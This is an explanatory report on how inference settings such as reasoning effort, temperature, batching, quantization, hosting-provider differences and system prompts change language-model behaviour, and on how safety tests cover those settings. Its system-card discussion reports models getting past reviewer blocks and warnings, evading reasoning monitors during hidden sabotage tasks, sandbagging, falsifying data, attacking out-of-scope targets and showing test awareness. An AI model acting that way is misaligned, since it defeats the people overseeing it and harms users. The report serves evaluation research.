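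The rate varied from 0% to 2.39% in a larger set of 15 models, and safety labels were no more likely to change than others. Of the safety changes, 159 were from compliance to refusal and 81 were from refusal to compliance. Batching therefore seems to add a little noise without consistently making models less safe. Larsen found much higher rates, 5% to 12%, at temperature 0, but he compared five runs per prompt and counted shifts to partial answers, and some of his flips came from the judge.

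Batch-invariant software can remove this source of variation by doing the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had seemed sensitive to batching. With standard software, 22 changed label, and with batch-invariant software none did. This supports the explanation that the order of additions caused the changes, at least in those cases.

### Do hosting providers serve the same model alike?

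Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many hosting providers may offer it under the same name. Each provider chooses its own numerical precision, software and default settings. Customers see only the outputs, which vary even when nothing has changed, so a single odd answer is weak evidence of a change.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. They collected one set of outputs from a provider and another from the weights that the developer had published, using the same prompts and temperature. They then compared the outputs with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

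$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here y and y′ are two outputs from the provider, z and z′ are two from the published weights, and k counts the positions where two texts have the same character. If the provider is running the same model, its outputs resemble the reference outputs as much as they resemble each other, and the measure is zero on average. A tester can check whether a larger value could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the outputs between the two sets and recalculating the measure.

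In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine providers, covering four of Meta's Llama models. A service failed only if its outputs matched neither those of the full-precision weights nor those of the 16-bit version. Eleven services failed, including all of Perplexity's. Chance cannot explain so many failures, because the false-alarm rate was about 1% per service. Some services differed from the published weights as much as a different model would. Only two providers disclosed changes that could affect outputs. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. Liang, a coauthor of the paper, is one of Together AI's founders, which the paper discloses.

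The test detects a difference but doesn't identify its cause or show whether it matters. The size of the difference was only moderately related to the change in coding accuracy, and Gao and colleagues did not measure refusals. The results are also more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about any provider today.

Later work suggests that some changes are hard to detect from outputs alone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether a tester can detect lower precision depends on the model and the prompts. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found output-based checks unreliable when a provider quantizes a model or substitutes another for only some requests. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) explains that a provider that usually serves the right model but sometimes sends requests to a degraded copy may look only slightly different on average. *DiFR* (2025) reports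 that some newer methods address sampling randomness by having the provider and the tester use the same seed, which leaves far fewer outputs that an honest provider could produce.

Providers can differ without deceiving anyone, since an honest provider may run the right weights with different software or a different way of splitting text into tokens. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that providers of the same open models in late 2025 differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they handled errors. The researchers didn't check whether the weights were the same. Their employer routes requests between providers, so it benefits when customers see those differences as important.

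Some developers now check the providers that serve their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, investigated complaints about poor test scores and traced many of them to incorrect decoding settings. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company then fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 on its own service when the model is reasoning. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its service and other providers' services, and released a set of tests with Kimi K2.6. The first test sends requests with other values for the fixed settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that the provider should reject these requests, because a provider that silently accepts them may produce worse output.

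The remaining tests cover reading text in images, visual reasoning, math, tool calls and coding. The math test uses long outputs because short ones can hide the effects of quantization. None of the six tests measures refusals or honesty. Kadadekar found that some quantized models lost most of their refusals but kept their text quality, so a provider could pass all six and still serve a less safe model.

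## Who chooses the settings?

Moonshot could fix the temperature on its own service, but it had to test other providers to learn what they did with the same model. A commercial request often passes through several companies, and each can choose some of the settings. Suppose a bank buys a coding assistant for its programmers. A software company built the assistant on a Claude model, which it accesses through Amazon's cloud. Every party in this table can influence the configuration used to answer a programmer's request.

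| Party | What it controls | What it sees | What it mainly wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Which settings exist, their defaults, and what each effort level means | Its own tests, and usage of its own services | Good results at a cost it can bear |
| Hosting provider (Amazon) | Hardware, batching, software, and which settings it passes on | Traffic, speed and errors | Cheap requests that don't fail |
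| Product team (the software company) | Default effort, output cap, system prompt, how much earlier reasoning to keep | Complaints, bills and its own tests | A quick product that users like |
| Business customer (the bank) | Which product and plan to buy, and sometimes a default for its staff | Its bill and its staff's results | Reliable work within a budget |
| User (the programmer) | Effort, if the product offers a choice | The answer, the wait, and perhaps a summary of the reasoning | A good answer soon |
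| The model | Whether to reason on a request, and for how long | The conversation, including the effort level | Nothing that the others need to assume; training shaped its habits |

One company can appear in several rows. In Claude Code, a coding agent that reads files, edits them and runs programs, Anthropic is both the developer and the product team. Anthropic says that its product team chooses a default balance between speed and quality, and the software sends that choice to the model as an effort level.

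Reasoning costs money. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) links the model's effort control to business customers' worries about expensive AI bills. Subscribers are more likely to notice the cost when they hit a usage limit. *Codex大改版口碑塌房，GPT-5.6成了Token刺客* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese article on complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, reports that an OpenAI employee recommends the Medium level for daily work. The employee says that Ultra can use five to ten times as many tokens on the same task.

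Software between the customer and the model can also drop settings or add its own. According to OpenRouter's *Sonnet 5*, OpenRouter silently ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k sent for that model, and the customer still gets a normal answer. A customer who set the temperature to 0 may therefore believe that the setting took effect. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* explains that Docker's agent software raises the output cap for small internal jobs, such as writing titles, so that hidden reasoning doesn't use up the whole allowance.

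Anthropic notes that each response comes with a count of reasoning tokens, so the product team can see afterwards how much the model reasoned. Users of the finished product can usually judge this only by how long they wait for a response.

Adaptive reasoning has given the model more control, because the model decides whether a request needs any reasoning. It can also make larger choices, such as whether to start subagents, which are extra model sessions. In tests of a coding product at high effort levels, Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5.2 start subagents to review its own work, which Claude Fable 5.1 did not do on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that subagents can make up a large part of a session's cost.

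### The Claude Code case

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with high effort as the default. Some users found that it used a lot of tokens and reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium effort the default on March 4, and two more changes followed within about six weeks.

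| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits, fewer tokens |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper return to idle sessions |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter replies |

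Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded with notices at startup, a visible effort selector and a keyword for requesting more reasoning, but most users stayed on medium. Anyone using Claude Code could have changed the setting, but in practice Anthropic had chosen it for most users. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. By late April the default was "xhigh" (one step above high) for Opus 4.7 and high for every other model.

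The second change concerned memory. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that at each step the model can draw on its reasons for the earlier ones. The service also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, to make the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache had expired and the user would have to pay for reprocessing anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point to save users money. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current task disappeared. The agent carried on but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tool. The deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users saw their usage limits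 drain faster.

The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had found no problem. Anthropic then removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Only the first two changes overlapped, for twelve days, which helps in interpreting the complaints. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found the tool sloppy for two weeks. A lower default can't explain that because he had overridden it, but the deletion bug could.

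The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing almost immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data because Anthropic had stopped showing the full reasoning text. Nolan dates the shift to late February through early March. If those dates are right, it began before the default changed.

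### Why internal tests missed it

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. Many employees were running a different version of Claude Code from the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated change to how the software displayed reasoning hid the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

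A 3% drop is also hard to detect. Suppose a model normally passes 70% of coding tasks and a new prompt lowers that by 3 percentage points. A tester who used different tasks for each prompt would need roughly 3,800 tasks per prompt to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

The effort change was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's tests had shown a small loss of quality at medium effort, and the company judged that users would accept it in return for speed. Better tests might have measured the loss more exactly, but they would not have shown whether users preferred quality or speed.

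### Did users know?

Anthropic says it explained the new default in a dialog inside the product. Cherny wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the dialog let people opt out and that Claude Code displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* quotes a post he wrote on March 6, two days after the change, about how to switch back. The company also pointed to its changelog, a running list of updates. Many users still complained that Anthropic had not highlighted the change, and Nolan says the company made it quietly.

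These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a person can dismiss a dialog without taking in what it means, and an automated job has nobody there to read it. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that quality drops are obvious in interactive work but may surface only several tasks later in an automated pipeline. Notice was also of little use to people who couldn't change the default. Nolan reports that at the time these included Pro subscribers using Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) or the desktop app.

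The complaint that users weren't told is stronger for the other two changes, since Anthropic's account mentions a dialog only for the first. Users of the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, can get more warning. Anthropic gave them a month's notice in its *Claude Platform release notes* before removing a faster serving mode from Claude Opus 4.8.

Users and competitors also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company told Axios that the change had nothing to do with compute limits or with Mythos, a larger model it was then testing. The published evidence isn't enough to determine whether a shortage motivated the change, because using fewer tokens both helps subscribers stay within their limits and frees Anthropic's hardware.

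### A test of quality, with no test of safety

Anthropic's account covers intelligence, coding quality, speed and token use. It gives no figures on refusals, honesty or risky actions, so the case doesn't show that the product became less safe. It is still good evidence that a default can change a product's behavior for weeks before its maker understands why.

It might have. In its guidance for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says that the model tends to go straight to action at lower effort, while at higher effort it may explain its plan first. A user who sees the plan has a chance to stop it. But Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, writes that effort also governs how many steps the agent takes before it checks back with the user. If lower effort means fewer steps between checks, a lower default could bring the user in sooner. These two effects would work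 against each other, and only a measurement could show which was larger.

Anthropic promised several controls:

- More of its staff will use exactly the version of Claude Code that the public has.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on each model, along with tests that remove individual lines.
- Any change that could "trade off against intelligence" will get a trial period, broader tests and a gradual release.
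- A new account on X will explain product decisions.

Anthropic also said it would improve its code review tool, which found the deletion bug in a later trial when it ran on Opus 4.7. Only the third promise would apply to another change in default effort. It covers changes that might make the model less intelligent, so a change that left the model just as good at coding but less likely to ask before deleting a file might not qualify.

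### Developers take back some controls

Customers can choose fewer settings on Anthropic's newer models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. The guide recommends steering the model through the prompt instead.

Control over reasoning has narrowed more gradually. Opus 4.8 reasons only if the customer turns reasoning on, but Opus 5 reasons by default. A company that changed only the model's name in its software would therefore also have turned reasoning on. The table combines the current defaults from *Claude Opus 5*, an Anthropic page that compares models, with the restrictions from Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*.

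| Model | Default effort | Can an API customer turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | High | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | Only the reasoning before a response, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |

Who chooses a setting can also depend on how a person accesses the model. Anthropic doesn't let users turn off reasoning for Opus 5 in the Claude app, but API customers can.

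Anthropic has also blocked some indirect ways of turning off reasoning. Some models let a customer force the response to begin with a tool call, and the response then contains no reasoning. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject such requests. A line in the prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from reasoning, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

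Anthropic labels these models "always on", although they can still skip reasoning on a simple request. Not letting customers switch reasoning off avoids some malfunctions. Anthropic reports that with reasoning off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call into its visible answer, so the call never runs.

Effort remains adjustable. Opus 5.5 has a lower default than Opus 5, which looks like a repeat of March 2026. But Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the newer model at medium matched or beat the older one at high on coding and office work, and that it tends to reason more per turn at the same level. Those comparisons also measured quality. A customer who moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without setting an effort level goes from medium to high, and would see only changes in cost, waiting time and results.

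Hosting providers can enforce the developer's limits. AWS rejects attempts to turn off reasoning on Fable 5.1, as Anthropic's own service does. Such an error is more useful to the customer than OpenRouter's lack of one, because it shows that the setting had no effect.

The trend is not industry-wide. Anthropic is withdrawing customers' option to turn reasoning off, but OpenAI has added it. Docker notes that older OpenAI reasoning models always reasoned internally, even when a customer asked for none, while GPT-5.6 and later models turn reasoning off when the effort level is set to "none".

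### Open-weight models

Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its settings. The developer can recommend a temperature or a sampling rule, but the operator can ignore the advice, store the weights in 4 bits, cut the reasoning short or replace the system prompt. Moonshot's tests can expose bad settings at other providers, but the company has no technical means of preventing them. A bank that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would become responsible for several rows of the first table, including testing the configuration it chose.

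This freedom is also why so much is known about temperature and refusals. Larsen and Howard's team could run open models under any configuration, but an outside researcher can't repeat those experiments on Opus 5.5. For temperature, this limitation matters less because customers can't use the untested values either. It matters more for hidden parts of the service, such as batching or numerical precision, which the company can change but outsiders can't.

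### Developer control or user choice?

The best argument for developer control is that it leaves fewer configurations to test. Four temperatures, three values of top-p, five effort levels and an on/off switch for reasoning make 120 combinations. If the developer fixes the sampling settings and keeps reasoning on, only the five effort levels remain. Users also have little basis for judging the safety effects. Someone who picks low effort to get a faster answer has no reason to suspect that low effort made GPT-oss-120b far less safe when long texts hid a harmful goal.

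The main argument against central control is that users know what their work needs. A company sorting millions of short messages, for example, may not need reasoning at all. Central control also means that mistakes affect more people. In the Claude Code case, one decision changed the tool for most of its users at once. Users who had explicitly chosen high effort had some protection, because Claude Code remembers that choice between sessions. Anthropic now advises API customers to set effort explicitly when they change models, which protects them from a change in the default but not from a change in what the level means.

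Choosing the highest reasoning level does not guarantee safety either. 爱范儿 quotes Matt Shumer, a well-known AI commentator, as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol, running at the highest reasoning level, accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. This is one user's account, and OpenAI was still investigating, so it does not show how often such accidents happen or whether the reasoning level contributed to them.

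The strength of the two arguments depends on the setting. Few customers lose much when a developer fixes the temperature, since they can still ask for more varied or more predictable writing in the prompt. Effort has a much larger effect on cost and waiting time, and the right level depends on the task, so fixing it would hurt more customers. A reasonable compromise is a floor, where the developer rules out the settings it considers unsuitable and leaves the rest to the customer. Opus 5.5 comes close to this, because customers can choose an effort level but can't turn reasoning off. But they can still choose low effort, so the floor protects them only if the model is safe enough at that level for their work.

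## Which settings do published safety tests cover?

A rule that allows low reasoning effort but forbids switching reasoning off is only as good as the tests behind it, and developers publish most of those tests in system cards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards both give some safety results for more than one setting, so "unaudited" is too strong. But the coverage is uneven. OpenAI varies reasoning effort in several tests but gives few details of how it ran its tests of harmful requests. Google's cards and those for open-weight models may differ.

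### Test conditions for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the conditions below in its text. A confirmation policy is a set of instructions about when an agent must stop and ask the user.

| What OpenAI tested | Reasoning effort | Attempts per task | Prompt and safeguards | More than one setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in chat | Not stated | Not stated | No system-level safeguards | Not stated |
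| False statements in chats that users had flagged | Several, including very low | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Deception in coding and search tasks | Maximum | Not stated | No standard developer prompt | Yes, several time budgets |
| Respect for restrictions | Maximum | Not stated | No system-level safeguards | Yes, several time budgets |
| Unintended harm in workplace software | Not stated | Not stated | With and without a confirmation policy | Yes |
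| Whether written reasoning reveals misconduct | Several, including medium | 3 or 10 in some tests | Varies | Yes |
| Cyberattack skills | Lowest level to Ultra, depending on the test | 4 or 5 in some tests | Varies | Yes |
| Biological knowledge | Not stated | 1 or 32 in some tests | Some tests used a version trained not to refuse | Not stated |

The text doesn't give the temperature or sampling rule for any of these tests. This omission probably matters less than the missing effort levels. In the experiments on open models, overall refusal rates changed fairly little at normal temperatures. Effort had a much larger effect in the experiment where harmful goals were hidden in long texts.

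Some of OpenAI's tests of harmful requests resemble that experiment. In the test conversations about self-harm and violence, the model typically has to infer the user's intent from the whole exchange because no single message reveals it. Astra did much better on these tests than earlier models. Low effort would be most likely to make a difference on this kind of test, but the text doesn't state which effort level Astra ran at.

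OpenAI reports that Astra makes fewer false statements than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement was especially large at very low latency and reasoning settings. This is useful to customers who need quick answers, but it compares the two models at each setting, so it doesn't show how many more errors Astra makes at low effort than at high.

### Is maximum effort the right condition?

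OpenAI's main results on agents' conduct come from runs at maximum effort. In one test, after an automatic reviewer blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, where the obstacle was a warning or an access error, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

Maximum effort suits a test of dangerous capabilities, which is meant to find the most a model can do. There is no similar reason to expect a model to behave worst at maximum effort. Most people probably don't run these models at that setting either. An OpenAI employee recommended medium effort for daily work with GPT-5.6.

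Two other results for Astra suggest that the choice of effort level matters. Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at "xhigh" effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level. At maximum effort, Astra's share rose to 50.6%. More effort therefore seems to go with more test awareness, at least between the top two levels, and good behavior at maximum effort is more likely to be a response to being tested.

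OpenAI partly addressed this problem by taking 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and having each model write the next turn, using the real product's software and system prompt. Astra produced 34 serious violations and Sol produced 73. Astra showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of these runs. When OpenAI dropped the cases where either model showed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. This is better evidence about normal use than the maximum-effort tests, although OpenAI doesn't state the effort level here either.

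The other result concerns monitoring, in which OpenAI uses a second model to read an agent's reasoning and look for misconduct. This works less well when there is little reasoning to read. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less reasoning than Sol, and more often wrote little or none. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol on almost every test at that level, though the gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer. When testers told Astra to carry out a hidden sabotage task, it evaded this kind of monitor more easily at lower effort. Monitors that also saw the model's actions caught nearly all of these cases, except deliberate underperformance on tests, which they often missed.

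So for monitoring, low effort is the harder case, and OpenAI tested it. Since "medium" means different amounts of reasoning for different models, OpenAI compared the models at equal lengths of reasoning as well as at equal effort levels. For example, it measured how often models could follow instructions about the style or content of their own reasoning, an ability that could help them hide things from a monitor. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra did this 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so comparing the models by effort level alone, a common mistake, would have mixed the effect of length with the difference between the models.

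OpenAI also tested Astra with reasoning switched off, a setting it has no current plans to offer customers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, reports that without written reasoning Astra had a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes on competition math problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the result holds, a short reasoning text is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model did little thinking.

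### From four minutes to a year

OpenAI's most systematic test of a setting examined the time budget in dots, its always-on agents built on Astra. The budget guides how long each dot works. To test long budgets with fewer resources, OpenAI simulated the passage of time by giving the model a deadline, a clock and a way to wait. The table shows how often Astra tried to get past a warning and how often it failed to tell the user that its search tool wasn't available.

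| Budget | Tried to get past a warning | Didn't mention the missing search tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| 30 minutes | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 4 hours | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 year | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Maximum reasoning budget | 17.4% | 1.6% |

The differences between time budgets are small. OpenAI says the one-year figure for warnings may be lower because the model engaged less with the task. The missing-tool rate was lowest at the maximum reasoning budget. If that difference is real, the maximum-budget result makes Astra look slightly more honest than a result at a lower budget would, though both are far from Sol's 77.8%.

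The number of tasks had a larger effect than the amount of time. In another test, a dot did a first task, then several related ones, then a final one, and had to work out what it was allowed to do in each. With five tasks in between, 8.6% of samples contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. The rate rose to 19.7% with ten. Adding a reasoning budget helped with ten tasks in between but made little difference with five.

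Some of these tests are so small that they could miss a fairly large effect of the setting. When permissions changed partway through a task, dots behaved correctly in 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%), and in 92.2% to 93.3% of episodes with various reasoning budgets. OpenAI saw no clear trend, but 45 out of 49 is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 97%.

### Capability tests come with more detail

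Developers tend to describe their tests of skill more fully. For hacking challenges, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) specifies 16 runs per challenge and a score called pass@12, which normally means the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If c of n runs succeeded, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A model that solved a challenge in 2 of 16 runs would have a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@12 of 95%, so nobody could interpret its score without knowing the number of attempts. The same is true of a refusal rate, but the number of attempts behind it often goes unmentioned.

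OpenAI gives still more detail about its expert hacking tests of Astra, which it ran at Ultra effort with web access and up to 64 subagents. The model took 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. On another benchmark, OpenAI plots success against the number of tokens used.

Some of this difference is justified. A capability test with too little compute can make a dangerous model look safe, so readers need to know how hard the testers tried. The results on effort and refusals suggest that a harmlessness test run at an unusually favorable setting can also make a dangerous model look safe.

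Publishing configurations also lets developers correct mistakes in public. Anthropic corrected the reported effort level at which Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high", which also shows that the top level doesn't always produce a model's best performance. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced a stated limit of 1 million tokens with "an unlimited token budget" for one test. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of the quality and safety of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Outsiders are unlikely to notice errors like these when a result is published without its configuration.

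HealthBench also shows the effect of verbosity, a setting that safety discussions rarely mention. At default verbosity, GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its score fell from 57.0 to 53.2 even after an adjustment for length. OpenAI says the score fell because the shorter answers covered fewer of the details that the test scores.

### When one setting can stand in for another

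GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Its table of results for harmful requests includes GPT-5.5 but not Pro.

Most of the separate tests measured dangerous capabilities, and Pro did better than the standard model on some of them. It scored 39.26% on a measure of biochemistry knowledge, compared with 32.32% for the standard model. On questions about hands-on laboratory problems related to biological weapons, the standard model scored below the experts' 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%. The test has only 60 questions, so Pro beat the experts by one question. OpenAI was already applying its safeguards for "High" biological capability to both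 versions, so the result didn't change how it treated them.

It is less clear that the standard model's refusals are a good guide to Pro's. On a deliberately difficult set of prompts about harassment, GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable response 82.2% of the time and broke OpenAI's policy in the other 17.8%. Like other errors, these failures could be consistent or scattered. Suppose that a system makes nine independent attempts and picks one. (Nine is only an example.)

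| How the system picks an answer | Failures if the same prompts always fail | Failures if every prompt fails 17.8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| By majority | 17.8% | 1.2% |
| An acceptable answer whenever there is one | 17.8% | Almost 0% |
| A policy-breaking answer whenever there is one | 17.8% | 82.9% |

Developers could unintentionally build something close to the last system if they select for the fullest or most helpful-looking answer and the selector rates refusals as unhelpful. The proxy is sound when the model's failures are consistent or when selection is unrelated to safety. It is cautious when selection favors safe answers and too optimistic when selection favors compliance. The experiments on open models found both stable and unstable prompts, so real results probably fall between the two columns.

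OpenAI's position is therefore a reasonable starting point, and the company is right to make an exception for cases where the setting could matter. But an average score can't identify those cases. To identify them, OpenAI would need to examine several responses to each prompt or test Pro directly.

The argument for a proxy is even weaker at low effort. A system that runs a model several times at least draws on the behavior that the test measured, but a model at low effort may skip the reasoning step that leads it to recognize the harm.

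### The prompt around the model

Even a complete list of inference-time settings would not fully describe what users encounter, because products also differ in their system prompts. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in its own app, claude.ai, and through the API with no system prompt. It found that safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in single messages and in longer conversations. A good result from claude.ai therefore may not hold for Opus 5 in a bank's software, which would have its own system prompt. That prompt could be better or worse than having none.

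OpenAI made a similar comparison, testing models with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. It gave the models tasks in workplace software with many opportunities to go wrong, and counted outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorized purchases.

| Model | All unintended outcomes, without → with policy | Unauthorized transactions, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% → 7.2% | 33.5% → 5.3% |
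| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% → 5.7% | 24.6% → 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% → 8.0% | 38.0% → 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% → 3.0% | 6.8% → 4.3% |

For the older models, a test without the policy would have greatly overstated the risk to an ordinary user, and a test with it would have understated the risk to an API customer who left it out. For Astra, the two tests give nearly the same result. Similarly, switching reasoning off made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to planted instructions, but not Opus 5. Newer models may depend less on these settings for this kind of safety, though two examples are too few to establish a trend.

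Safeguards outside the model make it harder to compare results between companies. OpenAI runs its harmful-request tests without system-level safeguards, to measure the model alone. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports results from the final model with safeguards included, unless it specifies otherwise. Refusal rates from the two companies may therefore measure different things. Anthropic also describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as configurations of the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards, so knowing which weights were tested isn't enough to tell which product a result belongs to.

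### What outside evaluators report

Independent testers must choose the same settings in less time. UK AISI is unusually clear about how much compute it allows. According to OpenAI, the institute's tests of GPT-5.5 allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. Performance was still improving at those limits, so the scores are a lower bound on what the model can do. The institute also reports scores by number of attempts. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt and 90.5% with five.

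Irregular, a security company, reports both how many of its long hacking scenarios a model solved at least once and the model's average success rate. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 at least once, but its average success rate was 26%. The number solved at least once matters more for an attacker who can keep trying, and the average matters more for one who risks being caught after a failure.

In tests of conduct, outside testers usually report the number of runs and the scenario, but they mention effort less often. In simulated hacking exercises, UK AISI checked whether Astra would attack internet targets that weren't part of the exercise. According to OpenAI, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. This change in wording affected Astra's behavior far more than any time budget did in OpenAI's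 own tests. Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so the rates may not apply to real networks.

Apollo's work on Astra shows why the number of runs matters as much as the settings. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo had three days with the model, and full access to its reasoning for two of them. Because the testing period was short and Astra was often aware of being tested, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

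## How should a safety evaluation cover the settings?

A tester has a limited number of runs to divide among prompts, repeated samples of each prompt, and configurations. The right division depends on what the test is supposed to show, so a test plan should start by defining that.

### Average or worst case?

A test can estimate how often a model fails across all the requests people send, or how often it fails under the worst settings anyone may choose. If r_c is the failure rate in configuration c, and w_c is the share of requests that run in it, the two targets are

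$$\bar r = \sum_c w_c\, r_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_{\max} = \max_c r_c$$

A model's average rate of harmful answers across settings can be far below its rate in the worst setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. On new medical questions, the model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with it off. If 95% of requests used reasoning, the average would be 4%.

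The average is better for estimating how much harm a service does overall, but the maximum is more useful for deciding whether customers should be able to turn reasoning off, because those who did would get the 42% rate. Kaplan altered this model on purpose, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary models. But the result shows that a test with reasoning on can miss a serious problem, and Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning both on and off. Gema and colleagues had already called for safety tests across the full range of reasoning lengths.

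Official guidance supports matching the statistic to the purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies that includes the US, the UK and the EU. It recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. However, it mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of refusals and of how models tend to behave. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says risk assessment should consider the computing resources available at inference, as far as developers can reasonably foresee them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires tests to match the model's expected use and gives adjusting test-time compute as an example.

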